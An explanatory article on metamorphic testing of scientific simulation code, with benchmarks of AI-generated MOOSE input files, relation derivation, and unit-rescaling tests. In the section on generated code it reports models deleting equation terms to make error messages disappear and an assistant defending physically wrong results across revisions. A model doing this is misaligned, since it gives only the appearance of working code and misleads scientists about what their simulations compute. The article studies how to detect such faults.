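# Metamorphic testing of AI-generated scientific code

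## Checking a program when the correct output is unknown

Metamorphic testing is a way to check software when nobody knows the correct output. The tester runs a program on one input, uses theory to predict how a change to that input should affect the output, then runs the program on the changed input and compares the two outputs. If they break the predicted relation by more than numerical error can explain, the program has a fault. The method dates from 1998 and works on many kinds of software. It suits scientific code particularly well, including the simulation code that language models now write from a plain description of a problem, because mathematics and physics provide many such relations.

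### The oracle problem

An ordinary software test pairs an input with the output the program should produce. For example, a test of a sorting routine might input 3, 1, 2 and check that the output is 1, 2, 3. A test oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. The most common kind is a reference output, a trusted correct output for a given input. Weyuker (1982) pointed out in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* that in practice testers often have no oracle, a difficulty now called the oracle problem.

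The correct output of scientific software is often unknown. *Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2018), a review of 62 studies, gives several reasons. People write much of this software to find out something that nobody yet knows, so they have at best approximate answers to compare with. Other programs do calculations too complex for anyone to work out the expected result independently, and some models are so uncertain that an input has no single right output. The review also cites scientists who retracted papers because of software faults, and others who believed they had to revise their physics until they found small faults in the code.

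Where reference outputs exist, experts have had to produce them and may have made mistakes. *SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024), for example, divides 80 research problems from 16 subfields of mathematics and the natural sciences into 338 subproblems, each with a solution written by scientists. Much of the later evidence on generated scientific code uses this benchmark. A language model writes a Python function for each subproblem, and the grader compares its results with the reference outputs. Some tests reproduce a published or analytical result, such as the temperature at which the two-dimensional Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, changes phase. At least two scientists from the relevant field checked every problem, and a third from outside it read the question for clarity.

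*SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports 263 defects in the 65 SciCode problems that evaluators use for testing, 192 of which caused the grader to reject correct code. Thirty-three of the defects were wrong reference outputs, one of which came from a wrong sign in a formula for rotation coefficients. After the team repaired the benchmark, the share of subproblems that twelve recent models solved rose from 45–60% to 84–98%. Much of the models' apparent weakness was due to faults in the oracle, and scores on the original SciCode should be read with that in mind.

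### Metamorphic relations

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, observed that testers rarely look again at tests a program has passed, and proposed using those tests to create new ones. One of their examples is a program that solves a system of linear equations by Gaussian elimination. The order of the equations doesn't affect the solution, so swapping two of them should leave the output unchanged. Chen and colleagues gave a faulty program three equations in three unknowns, and it returned the correct solution, (0, 0, 1/3). When they swapped the second and third equations, it reported that no solution existed. The fault was in the step that chooses which row to eliminate with, and it didn't affect the result in the original order. Substituting the first answer back into the equations would not have revealed the fault, since that answer was correct.

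The general definition runs as follows. Let f be the function that the program should compute. A metamorphic relation is a property that f necessarily has across two or more inputs and their outputs. For two inputs, *GenMorph* (2023), which describes a tool for generating such relations automatically, writes it as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

If the inputs satisfy the relation Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy Rₒ. The run on x₁ is the source run, and the run on the transformed input x₂ is the follow-up run. A violation is a pair of runs whose outputs break Rₒ by more than the tester allows.

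The sine function is the standard example. For every x, sin(x) = sin(π − x), so Rᵢ is the condition x₂ = π − x₁, and Rₒ is the condition that the two outputs are equal. If x₁ = 1.234, then x₂ is 1.907593 to six decimal places, and a correct program returns 0.943818 for both, though the tester doesn't need to know that value. If the programmer has confused radians with degrees, the program returns about 0.0215 for the source run and 0.0333 for the follow-up run, which violates Rₒ and reveals the mistake.

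A program that returns 0 for every input passes the same test, at 1.234 and at every other value, because 0 always equals 0. So does a program that returns twice the sine. *Datamorphic Testing* (2019) defines the relation as one that holds if the program is correct, so a program can satisfy it and still be wrong. If the test is sound, meaning that correct code always passes it, a violation proves that the program has a fault. A pass shows only that the program has no fault that this relation can expose on these inputs. Using several different relations can expose more faults. For example, both of these programs would fail a check that the squares of sin(π/2 + x) and sin(x) add to 1. Some faults, though, violate none of the relations that a tester is likely to think of.

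The follow-up input may also depend on the source run's output, as the broader definition in *MR-Scout* (2023) allows. Chen and colleagues had already used this approach to test programs that find the shortest route through a network, where the answer is hard to verify in all but small networks. If the program returns a route from x to y of length p that passes through a point v, the tester can run it again from x to v and from v to y. The two lengths must add up to p.

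Tsigkanos, Rani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Variable Discovery with Large Language Models for Metamorphic Testing of Scientific Software* that a single input and its output can generate a very large number of metamorphic test cases. Writing down a relation that holds is harder, because it requires enough knowledge of the subject.

### Numerical error, verification and validation

Most numerical programs cannot be expected to satisfy an exact equality. Computers store numbers with a finite number of digits, usually about sixteen, and the resulting discrepancy is called rounding error. Because π does not fit into sixteen digits, the follow-up input in the sine example is slightly off, and even a good sine routine may return two values that differ in the last digit.

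Truncation error, which arises when a program replaces continuous equations with a finite grid, time step or series, is often far larger than rounding error. For example, a program might approximate the sine by the first three terms of its series, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120. Even if every line of code is correct, it returns 0.9447 for 1.234 and 0.9612 for π − 1.234, although the two inputs have the same sine.

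A tester sets a tolerance, the largest disagreement between outputs that the test accepts. If the tolerance is too small, the test reports false violations in code that correctly implements the intended method. If it is too large, the test misses real faults. Hu and colleagues found a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ in SciCode, which is tighter than ordinary double-precision arithmetic can meet, so correct programs failed. Kanewala and Bieman list choosing a tolerance among the ongoing difficulties of testing scientific software, and note that rounding and truncation error can also mask a fault.

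Numerical error aside, a program's output can differ from reality because the code solves its equations incorrectly or because the equations do not describe the real system. Verification checks for the first problem and validation for the second. A simulation of a cooling metal rod may solve its equation perfectly and still give the wrong temperatures, because the equation has no term for the heat the real rod loses to the air. Metamorphic relations derived from the equation are a verification tool, so the rod simulation would pass them all, and only measurements would reveal the missing heat loss.

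Kanewala and Bieman found that scientists tend to treat the code and the model as one thing, running the code to assess the model without checking separately for faults in the code. Scientists who do this can easily mistake a programming error for a flaw in the model, or take a plausible result as evidence that both are correct.

### Generated code that runs and is wrong

Scientists who write a simulation by hand enter each term of the equation themselves, but those who ask a language model for it may never look at the terms. The easiest sign of success to check is then that the code runs. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable that sign is.

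Their study, from May 2026, uses MOOSE, an open-source program for simulating coupled physical processes. A MOOSE user describes a simulation in an input file that lists its components. Components called kernels each add a term to the governing equation, and others set the boundary conditions. Software can therefore reconstruct the equation from the file without running the simulation. The researchers built MooseBench, a benchmark of 220 simulation problems written in plain language. The problems cover seven families of physics, including heat conduction, elasticity and flow through porous rock. An expert wrote a reference input file for each problem.

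Scoring compares the terms, boundary conditions, initial conditions, coefficients and treatment of time in the generated file's equation with those in the expert's. The weights of these items range from 4 for a missing time derivative, which changes the type of equation, to 1 for a wrong value and less than 1 for minor errors. The score is 1 minus the failed items' share of the total weight. Song and colleagues counted a file as wrong if it scored below 0.85.

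Three language models then wrote the files and repaired them using the error messages from MOOSE. The percentages are out of all 220 cases.

| Model | Ran | Ran, score 0.85 or above | Ran, score below 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.2% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 74.1% | 35.0% | 39.1% |

About half of the files that ran encoded the wrong physics. When the models received a report on the mismatches in the equation instead of the error messages, that share fell to between 28% and 31%.

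"Ran" includes any simulation that began solving before its first error, or showed no error for two seconds, so some of these runs might have failed later. The score also largely fails to detect wrong numbers. Of 766 imperfect first drafts, 12.5% had mistakes only in coefficients or material properties, and these averaged 0.94, well above the threshold. In one example from the paper, a model wrote a thermal conductivity of 0.3 where the problem gave 3, and the result looked plausible but showed heat spreading ten times too slowly. The second column of percentages must therefore include some faulty simulations too. Stronger models have appeared since, but Hamdi and Shor (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, still found agents submitting incorrect code after it had passed the agents' own checks.

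Part of the trouble comes from the repair step itself. Faced with an error message about a component that refers to an undefined quantity, a model will often delete the component. The message goes away, and so does a piece of the physics. In one elasticity problem the model removed every term for the stress in the material, and the score fell from 0.61 to zero. Deleting the time derivative has a less obvious effect. The equation for heat flowing through a rod is

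ρcₚ ∂T/∂t − ∇·(k∇T) = 0,

where T is temperature, t time, ρ density, cₚ heat capacity and k conductivity. Without its first term, and with constant k, it becomes ∇²T = 0, which describes the temperatures that the rod settles into eventually. The program converges at once and draws a smooth temperature field. This is a silent failure: code that runs and gives plausible output but computes the wrong thing.

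Asking the model whether the output makes sense may not help. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) follows a researcher new to MOOSE who used GPT and Claude models to simulate the growth of graphene from methane gas. In one version, the graphene covered the surface about 200 times too fast, partly because the code lacked the term that slows growth as the surface fills. Over three revisions, the assistant gave physical arguments that the wrong results were reasonable. Elsewhere, an inlet velocity of about four times the correct value went unnoticed for thirteen prompts. This single case study cannot show how often such things happen, but people with the researcher's background are likely to rely on generated code.

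An expert's reference would have shown whether the program was correct in each of these cases. *LQCDMaster* (2026) describes an agent that writes code for lattice quantum chromodynamics, the simulation of the strong nuclear force on a grid. Several of its calculations passed syntax checks and test runs, and only numerical comparison with experts' code showed that they were wrong. No such code exists for a quantity that nobody has computed before.

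A follow-up run can reveal the error in the rod simulation that omits the time derivative. This run starts the whole rod ten degrees hotter and holds its ends at the same temperatures as before. According to the heat equation, the interior should be warmer shortly after the start than it was at that point in the source run. The faulty simulation returns the same temperatures in both runs.

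## Finding relations and checking that they apply

The test that reveals the missing time derivative in the rod simulation uses a relation derived from the heat equation. Testers usually derive such relations by hand and have to check that each one holds for the problem, because correct code will fail one that does not. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes this manual work as a long-standing obstacle to wider use of metamorphic testing. Much of the work of deriving and checking relations can follow a fixed procedure.

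### From an equation to a test

The tester should derive relations from the written equations and the task description, never from the generated code, because a relation derived from the code may hold only because of a fault. For example, in the rod simulation that omits the time derivative, the output depends only on the temperatures at the ends. A tester who derived a relation from that code would conclude that the starting temperatures should not affect the output, and the code would pass the resulting test. Zheng and colleagues cite studies in which language models derived relations from source code. Such relations can help protect code that people already trust from accidental changes, but they cannot show that new code solves the right equation.

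The next step is to list changes to the input that leave the problem equivalent or change the answer in a predictable way. Suppose the rod has constant properties, loses no heat to the air and has ends that stay at fixed temperatures. The tester could add the same amount to every temperature, turn the rod around, or double its conductivity and heat capacity together. Hiremath, Claus and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models*, write such relations as

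f(g(x)) = h(f(x))

where x is the input to the source run, g is the change to the input and h is the change that should follow in the output. If g adds c degrees to the starting temperatures and to both end temperatures, h adds c degrees to every temperature in the output. If g turns the rod around, h reverses the order of the output. If g doubles the conductivity and the heat capacity, h does nothing.

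To check a relation, the tester substitutes the transformed solution into the equation. If T satisfies

ρcₚ ∂T/∂t = k ∂²T/∂x²

then so does T + c, because the derivatives of a constant are zero. T + c also matches the new starting and end temperatures. Since the problem has only one solution, T + c must be the answer to the changed problem.

The substitution also shows when the relation fails. If the rod loses heat to air at temperature Tₐ, the right-hand side gains a term −H(T − Tₐ), and T + c satisfies the new equation only if Tₐ also rises by c. If the rod radiates heat, the loss depends on the fourth power of the absolute temperature and the relation fails altogether. The tester should record these conditions next to the relation, along with the range of physically valid inputs. For instance, subtracting 300 from a room temperature in kelvin gives a temperature below absolute zero.

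The last step is a runnable check, which can be very short:

```python
def shift_test(simulate, start, left, right, c=10.0, tol=1e-8):
    source = simulate(start, left, right)
    follow_up = simulate(start + c, left + c, right + c)
    return abs(follow_up - (source + c)).max() <= tol
```

Here `start` is an array of starting temperatures, and `left` and `right` are the temperatures of the ends. The function runs the simulation twice and returns true if every temperature in the follow-up run is within 10⁻⁸ degrees of the prediction. The tolerance can be this small because standard finite-difference methods satisfy the relation exactly, apart from rounding error. Repeating the test with uneven starting temperatures can catch more faults, since many have no effect on a rod that is equally warm everywhere.

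The simulation without a time derivative passes this test because its output rises with the end temperatures. A tester therefore needs several kinds of relations.

### The main kinds of relation

The examples in the table all concern the same rod, with fixed end temperatures except where the table mentions insulation.

| Kind | Example | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | Doubling the conductivity and the heat capacity leaves all temperatures unchanged | Heat also escapes to the air, at a rate the tester has not doubled |
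| Symmetry | Reversing the starting temperatures and swapping the end temperatures reverses the output | The material varies along the rod |
| Linearity | Doubling all starting and end temperatures doubles all temperatures in the output | The conductivity depends on temperature |
| Conservation | With insulated ends, the total heat is the same whether the run stops early or late | The rod has a heater inside it |
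| Direction | A hotter start gives a hotter rod later | A cooling system switches on above a certain temperature |
| Limiting case | Rods with the same end temperatures but different starts approach the same final temperatures | The ends are insulated, so the starting heat stays in the rod |
| Grid refinement | Each halving of the grid spacing changes the output less than the one before | The grid is too coarse to capture the temperature profile |

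Changing units, such as from metres to centimetres, is a form of rescaling that applies to almost any physical calculation. The other kinds depend more on the particular problem.

Linearity is easy to assume wrongly. A program is linear if its response to a combination of inputs is the same combination of its separate responses:

f(αx₁ + βx₂) = αf(x₁) + βf(x₂)

Doubling the load on a steel beam doubles its deflection while the load is small, but not once the steel begins to yield. A correct simulation of a yielding beam would violate the relation, and the tester would get a false alarm.

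*NOETHER* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious case of a relation that fails, in simulations of nuclear reactors. Control rods absorb neutrons, so inserting a group of them lowers the reactivity, a measure of how far the chain reaction is from just sustaining itself. Inserting two groups together does not lower it by the sum of their separate effects, because each group changes the distribution of neutrons around the other. For neighbouring groups, the difference is typically tens to hundreds of pcm (1 pcm is 0.00001 in reactivity). Simulators usually converge to within 1 pcm, so a test that assumed additivity would fail a correct simulator. A tester could easily assume additivity because the equation for the neutrons is linear in the number of neutrons, but the reactivity is not linear in the materials that the neutrons pass through. Testers therefore have to check linearity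 for the particular input and output they are using.

### Direction and limiting cases

A direction relation predicts only whether an output rises or falls as an input increases, so it is written as an inequality. If θ₁ ≤ θ₂, then f(θ₁) ≤ f(θ₂) for an output that rises, and f(θ₁) ≥ f(θ₂) for one that falls. Such a relation is useful when the size of the effect depends on details that the tester can't work out by hand. For example, if the rod's conductivity varies with temperature, the tester needs a simulation to find out how much warmer each point will be after a hotter start, but no point can end up colder.

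The inequality as written allows the two outputs to be equal, so the simulation without a time derivative satisfies it. The test has to demand a minimum increase, which the tester can estimate from a simpler case. For the earlier test, in which the follow-up run starts ten degrees hotter, assume constant properties. The difference between the two runs then obeys the heat equation itself, starting at ten degrees everywhere and staying at zero at the ends. After a brief initial period, the difference at the middle of the rod is approximately

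(40/π) exp(−π²αt/L²)

where L is the length of the rod and α = k/(ρcₚ). At time 0.1L²/α this comes to about 4.7 degrees, so a required increase of one degree leaves plenty of room for numerical error. By time L²/α the difference is less than a thousandth of a degree, and a correct simulation looks almost the same as the faulty one. The time at which the tester compares the runs is therefore one of the conditions of the relation.

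Direction relations fail when two effects compete. In the reactors that Li and colleagues discuss, water slows the neutrons down, which helps them to cause fission. Warmer water is less dense and slows fewer of them, so heating it normally lowers the reactivity. But the water also contains dissolved boron, which absorbs neutrons. As the water expands, some of the boron leaves with it, which raises the reactivity. US rules require that the net effect not be positive at full power. It can be slightly positive at zero power early in the life of the fuel, when the water contains the most boron. A test that requires the reactivity to fall when the water warms therefore needs to specify the power and the boron concentration.

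A limiting-case relation describes how a program's output should behave as a parameter approaches a particular value. Sometimes the limit is a simpler problem that has a known answer or that a trusted program can solve. For example, a relativistic simulation of an orbit should agree more closely with a Newtonian one as the speeds fall.

The test can also work when nobody knows the limit. A pendulum's period, the time it takes to swing back and forth, is slightly longer for wide swings than for narrow ones, and for small angles the excess is nearly proportional to the square of the angle. A tester can simulate swings of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 radians and compare the three periods. The difference between the last two should be about a quarter of the difference between the first two. For a pendulum with a period of two seconds, these differences are about 0.004 and 0.015 seconds, so the errors in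 the simulated periods must be smaller than that. If the program uses the common approximation sin θ ≈ θ in the equation of motion, all three periods will be the same and the program will fail the test.

Going closer to the limit does not always improve such a test. With a swing of 10⁻⁸ radians, the excess is too small to register in double precision. In some problems, the limit itself behaves differently from the cases near it. A fluid with very low viscosity still exerts drag on a sphere moving steadily through it, whereas the standard solution for a fluid with no viscosity gives no drag. A test that required the drag to approach zero as the viscosity does would fail a correct program.

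### Attempts to make the search systematic

People who list relations by hand can overlook some, so researchers have tried to automate the search. Hiremath and colleagues proposed a machine-learning method for an ocean model in 2020 and extended it in 2021. Their example program calculates the kinetic energy of the ocean surface from the sea level η. It first finds the velocities of the water,

u = −(G/F) ∂η/∂y and v = (G/F) ∂η/∂x,

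where G is the acceleration due to gravity and F measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The kinetic energy is half the average of u² + v² over the grid.

The team first derived relations by hand from these equations. The energy should stay the same if the tester multiplies G and F by the same number, scales η, x and y together, swaps x and y, or reverses either direction. The model ocean is cyclic, so water leaving one edge re-enters at the opposite edge. The energy should therefore also stay the same if the tester shifts all the sea levels by several grid cells, wrapping them around at the edges. The team tried these changes on a version of the program that ignored the cyclic boundaries. Only the wrap-around shifts changed the energy, which pointed directly to the fault. In a model of an ocean with coasts, the same result would have been a false alarm.

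The automatic search looks for changes to the input that leave the output alone. Each candidate has the form g(x) = Γx + β, where Γ is a matrix and β is a fixed offset. The algorithm alters Γ and β at random and tries to minimize

J(g) = ∫ |f(g(x)) − f(x)| / (ε + ∏ᵢ |g(x) − gᵢ(x)|²) dx

where the gᵢ are the changes it has already found, beginning with no change at all, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The numerator is small if g hardly affects the output. The denominator is small if g resembles an earlier find, which makes the cost large and pushes the search towards something new. The method found several relations, though the team suspected that each was a chain of simpler ones and would be difficult to explain in physical terms.

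In this formula, f is the program, not the equation, so a search on the version with the boundary fault would reject the wrap-around shift, which that version violates. Relations from such a search can suggest ideas or help compare two versions of a program, but someone still has to check them against the equations.

NOETHER, from May 2026, starts from the mathematics instead. Li and colleagues named it after Emmy Noether, who showed in 1918 how to derive conservation laws from symmetries. A person first lists the operators that matter for a family of programs. An operator is anything that acts on an input or an output, such as a rotation, a change of temperature or a refinement of the grid. The person then sorts the operators into eight groups:

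- symmetries
- order, which covers both direction and linearity
- self-adjoint operators, which give the same result when two quantities exchange roles
- reversal of time
- limits, including grid refinement
- the general shape of a solution, such as a single peak
- comparisons between numerical methods of different accuracy
- rules for rewriting an expression in an equivalent form, as in database queries

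The remaining steps are mechanical. For each group, the procedure finds the properties that every correct program in the family must have and uses a fixed template to turn each property into a relation. It then merges equivalent relations and collects the results into patterns.

One relation for neutron simulations shows what this can add. Suppose a source S emits neutrons and a detector has sensitivity S† at each point. An ordinary run calculates the neutron distribution φ, and multiplying φ by S† and summing over all points gives the detector's reading. An adjoint calculation starts from the detector and calculates φ†, which is how much a neutron at each point would contribute to the reading. Multiplying φ† by S and summing over all points must give the same number. Li and colleagues' earlier catalogue of 84 reactor relations had no separate pattern for this property. They acknowledge that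 the property is textbook physics and that reactor physics partly inspired their choice of groups, so NOETHER did not discover it.

The paper proves two theorems about the mechanical part. The first is that every relation the templates can produce from a single group belongs to exactly one pattern, which the authors accept is true by construction. The second is that if a finite number n of basic operators generates all the others, the procedure takes time proportional to at most n log n multiplied by the time needed to analyse the slowest operator. Neither theorem guarantees that the eight groups are sufficient. Some programs may need further groups, including simulations of many bodies moving under gravity and methods based on random sampling, both common in science.

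Li and colleagues also disproved the stronger conjecture that their procedure finds every relation expressible in terms of the operators. One counterexample is the combined effect of two groups of control rods. The other is that the effect of water temperature on reactivity depends on the amount of boron. Both are standard requirements for reactor simulators, and each takes four runs to check. For the control rods, the four runs use neither group, each group alone, and both together. The templates handle one operator group and one direction of change at a time, so they cannot produce either relation.

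NOETHER also predicts which faults some relations will miss. Consider a function that returns the midpoint (a + b)/2 of two numbers. Doubling both inputs should double the output, but it also doubles the output of the faulty versions (a − b)/2 and 2(a + b), and of one that always returns zero. A scaling test cannot detect any fault that leaves the function scaling in the same way. NOETHER tests this prediction on six small Java functions using mutants, which are copies of a program with one deliberate fault each. Scaling relations detected 2 of 44 mutants. Of the three mutants of the midpoint function, scaling detected none, swapping the inputs detected one, and adding the same number to both inputs detected all three.

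Both mutants that scaling detected were versions of a function that calculates the hypotenuse of a triangle. One replaced the square root with 1, which breaks the scaling. The other always returned zero, which the paper also counts as breaking the scaling. But zero doubled is still zero, so something else must explain why the test detected that mutant.

In a comparison on eight Java functions, none of them a scientific simulation, relations derived with NOETHER detected 26 of 62 mutants, and relations from GenMorph detected 40. Most of the gap came from the functions for the greatest common divisor and the least common multiple. One of NOETHER's relations for these functions changed the sign of both inputs, but the functions remove minus signs first, so the main calculation was identical in both runs. The same can happen with scientific code that normalizes its input first. GenMorph has the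 limitation that it treats the existing program as correct, because it looks for relations that detect mutants of that program.

### Relations proposed by language models

Language models can propose relations quickly, but many of the proposals in the published studies were wrong. In *Can Large Language Models Discover Metamorphic Relations?*, presented at the software engineering conference SANER, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to propose relations for 37 programs from earlier research on metamorphic testing. They found that 34% of the GPT-3.5 proposals and 50% of the GPT-4 proposals were valid. Most of the valid ones (83% for GPT-3.5 and 88% for GPT-4) had not appeared in the earlier studies. The programs covered many kinds of software, so these percentages do not measure performance on scientific code in particular. Both models date from 2023, and current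 ones would probably do better.

In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (March 2025), Zhang, Towey and colleagues asked GPT-4 for eight relations for each of nine programs, giving it only a brief description of each program and its main inputs and outputs. Four of the programs were mathematical or scientific: the sine function, linear regression, Fourier analysis and weather forecasting. The others were adding a list of numbers, finding shortest paths and three applications in driving and traffic control. Human experts scored the text of each relation out of 3 for correctness, but nobody ran the tests.

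The average scores ranged from 1.6 for weather forecasting and traffic control to 2.7 for shortest paths. The experts also took off marks for relations that merely restated what the program should do, so the scores can't be read as the share of valid relations. This is one reason the sine function scored only 2.4 despite its many well-known identities. A version of GPT-4 that the team set up as an evaluator gave every relation full marks.

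Many of the faulty proposals were too vague to test. For weather forecasting, GPT-4 suggested that scaling the input data should lead to "predictable output changes", without saying which. Others left out a condition. GPT-4 proposed that adding a constant to the data in a regression should affect only the intercept, the constant term in the fitted equation. That is true of a simple linear model, but the experts pointed out that it can fail if the model includes interactions between variables. Another proposal was that adding a variable equal to zero everywhere should leave the coefficients unchanged. But the new variable's coefficient could be anything, so a correct program might stop with an error.

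At least one relation that GPT-4 generated was false. It was that shortening roads that are not on the shortest route never changes that route. Suppose the direct road from A to B is 5 kilometres long and the route through C is 6 kilometres, 3 to C and 3 from C to B. If the road from A to C shrinks to 1 kilometre, the route through C is only 4 kilometres and becomes the shortest. Some of the experts must have missed this error, because the average score for shortest paths was higher than 2.63, the maximum possible if they had all given the relation zero, as the scoring rules required. Trying a relation on a small example is a better check than judging whether it sounds plausible.

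*NOETHER* provides some further evidence, again from general software. Li and colleagues collected 487 proposed relations from ChatGPT and DeepSeek for ten small Java functions. Of these, 212 matched relations that the team had derived by hand. The paper does not report what faults the other 275 could detect.

A model may apply even a valid relation incorrectly. *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent* (Akhond and Uddin, 2025) describes CodeMetaAgent, a system that uses nine relations from the research literature. Five of them turn existing tests into new ones, for example by reordering a list. Akhond and Uddin evaluated the system with four language models on 542 general Python problems, none of them scientific. Between 75.5% and 93.1% of the new tests were correct, depending on the model and the set of problems, compared with 72.1% to 89.5% when the models wrote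 tests from the problem description alone.

CodeMetaAgent uses the other four relations to rewrite the problem description before a model writes the code, for instance by paraphrasing it or breaking it into steps. Using all four raised the share of problems that models solved at the first attempt by 2 to 17 percentage points. It's not clear that the rewriting itself caused the gain, some of which may have come from giving the model more chances. On one set of problems, Qwen3-Coder solved 78% within five attempts with the best single rewriting, the same as with the original description, and 84% with all four together.

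To remove incorrect tests, CodeMetaAgent runs each one on a reference solution. A tester without a reference solution can often use an exact answer to a simpler problem. If both ends of the rod stay at zero and the starting temperature is sin(πx/L), the temperature at any later time is

sin(πx/L) exp(−π²αt/L²).

Suppose a model generates the relation "doubling the conductivity doubles the fall in temperature by a given time." When the exponent is −1, the middle of the rod has lost 63% of its starting temperature. With twice the conductivity, it would have lost 86%, so the relation is false. A false relation can still pass this check. For example, "swapping the end temperatures leaves the output unchanged" is true of this rod, because both ends are at zero, but not of a rod with one hot end and one cold end.

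## Changing the units

A physical quantity doesn't depend on the unit used to measure it. A pendulum swings at the same rate whether its length is given as one metre or 100 centimetres. A program that calculates its period should therefore give the same answer in both units, provided the tester converts every input for the follow-up run.

Code that adds or compares quantities with different units usually breaks this relation. For example, adding 2 seconds to 3 metres gives 5, while adding 2 seconds to 300 centimetres gives 302, which is not 100 times 5.

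### The pendulum

For small swings, the period of a pendulum is

T = 2π√(L/g)

where L is its length and g the acceleration due to gravity. If L is 1 m and g is 9.81 m/s², the period is 2.006 seconds. In centimetres, L is 100 and g is 981, and the period is the same. The table shows what a correct program and three others return in different units, with all results converted to seconds.

| Program | Metres and seconds | Centimetres and seconds | Metres and minutes |
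|---|---|---|---|
| Correct formula | 2.006 | 2.006 | 2.006 |
| 9.81 written into the code | 2.006 | 20.06 | 120.4 |
| 2π left out | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.319 |
| g/L instead of L/g | 19.68 | 19.68 | 70,846 |

The program with 9.81 written into it fails when the units change. It is correct when lengths are in metres and times are in seconds. If its documentation specifies those units, the follow-up run violates the program's requirements. The failure still reveals a hidden assumption that could cause errors later. Making g an input removes that assumption.

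Leaving out 2π makes the answer wrong by the same factor in all units, so the test can't detect it. The program with the fraction upside down passes when only the unit of length changes, because the units of length in g and L cancel, but it fails when the unit of time changes. A tester should therefore change each basic unit at least once.

Dimensional analysis, the study of what units alone imply about a formula, shows how much such tests can establish. Suppose the tester measures length in units of the pendulum's own length, and time in units of √(L/g). Then L and g both equal 1, so the period can depend only on the mass and the angle of swing θ. It can't depend on the mass, because switching from kilograms to grams would change that number and nothing else. The formula must therefore be T = √(L/g) φ(θ) for some function φ. For small swings φ is about 2π, but a program that used any other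 function of θ would also pass these tests.

### Kennedy's theorem

Kennedy (1997), in *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure*, proved that a large class of programs must satisfy relations like these. The proof concerns a small programming language in which a number's type, the label that tells the compiler what sort of value it is, includes a unit. A function can also have a type that covers every unit at once. For example, a function that returns the area of a square takes a length in any unit u and gives a result in u². The theorem states that every function f of this type satisfies

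f(kx) = k²f(x)

for any positive conversion factor k. A side of 3 metres gives an area of 9 square metres. A side of 300 centimetres must give 100² times that number, or 90,000 square centimetres. If the result is in uⁿ, the factor is kⁿ.

The theorem follows from the rules of the language. A program can add, subtract or compare two numbers only if they have the same unit, while multiplication and division combine units. Zero can have any unit, but every other number written into the code has none. Multiplying all the inputs in u by a positive factor k therefore multiplies every intermediate result in u by k and every one in u² by k². This doesn't change which of two numbers with the same unit is larger, so comparisons give the same result in both runs and the program follows the same path.

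Languages such as Python and Fortran don't enforce these rules, so a tester has to run the program to check the relation. Writing the relation down requires only the units of the inputs and outputs. Kennedy's *Formalizing an Extensional Semantics for Units-of-Measure* treats this behaviour under scaling as the essence of using units correctly, and applies it even to functions that exist only as machine code or run on an analogue computer.

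The theorem also explains why some numerical methods depend on units. Kennedy showed that basic arithmetic is not enough to write a useful square root function that takes a number in u² and returns one in u. Such a function needs a first guess in u, and the only one it can construct from its input is zero, which doesn't help.

A fixed first guess makes the error depend on the units. Newton's method for the square root of A repeatedly replaces a guess x with the average of x and A/x. For an area of 2 square metres, four steps from a first guess of 1 give 1.414214 metres, correct to six decimal places. For the same area in square centimetres, 20,000, four steps from 1 give 1,255 centimetres instead of 141. Kennedy solves this by making the first guess an input, so that it changes with the units.

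### Checking units without running the program

Some compilers can find unit errors by examining the code, which is called static checking. Microsoft's F# language has this built in, and *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024) cites packages for R, Haskell and C++. Another approach is to attach units to values while the program runs. In the Python library saiunit, for example, the cube root of a volume in cubic metres is in metres (*cbrt*).

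Static checking covers every line, including lines that a test run never reaches, but it relies on a person or a language model to label the inputs and constants correctly. In the pendulum code with 9.81 written into it, a checker would accept the number if it were labelled m/s² and report an error if it had no label. It would not detect a missing factor of 2π.

A static checker can also reject correct code. The geometric mean of several lengths is a length, but the usual formula first multiplies the lengths, and the unit of that product depends on how many there are. In Kennedy's language, the formula therefore works only for numbers without units. The programmer can avoid this by dividing all the lengths by the first one, then multiplying the resulting mean by that first length. A rescaling test accepts the usual formula, because doubling all the lengths doubles the result.

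Rescaling works in any language and needs no labels in the code, but it checks only the parts of the program that the test runs execute. Kennedy points out that a unit error doesn't by itself make a program crash. Without one of these checks, the error can easily go unnoticed.

### Rescaling in the MOM6 ocean model

MOM6, version 6 of the Modular Ocean Model, is a Fortran program that simulates the ocean and is included in some climate models. *Property Testing for Ocean Models* (2025) explains that developers of ocean and atmosphere models rely heavily on comparing a model with reference solutions or with its earlier versions. MOM6's developers also test its units of measurement automatically on every proposed change.

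MOM6's *Dimensional Consistency Testing* describes how the model rescales its inputs internally. The model reads them in metres, kilograms and seconds, multiplies them by powers of 2 that depend on their units, does the calculation, and converts the results back. The developers compare the outputs of runs with different powers, which should match to the last bit.

MOM6 can rescale eight quantities separately: time, horizontal length, height, the thickness of the ocean's layers, density, heat content, temperature and salinity. Height and horizontal length are both in metres, so an ordinary unit checker would accept code that confused them. Rescaling them by different factors can expose the mistake.

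Hallberg, Adcroft and Ward (2020), in *Self-consistency Testing in the MOM6 Ocean Model in Support of Open Development*, illustrate the method with a formula that updates the velocity u of the water:

u_new = u_old − Δt g (η₂ − η₁)/Δx

Here Δt is the time step, and η₁ and η₂ are the heights of the sea surface at two points a distance Δx apart. If Δt is 60 s, g is 9.8 m/s², Δx is 1,000 m, and the surface rises by 0.02 m between the points, the velocity falls by 0.01176 m/s.

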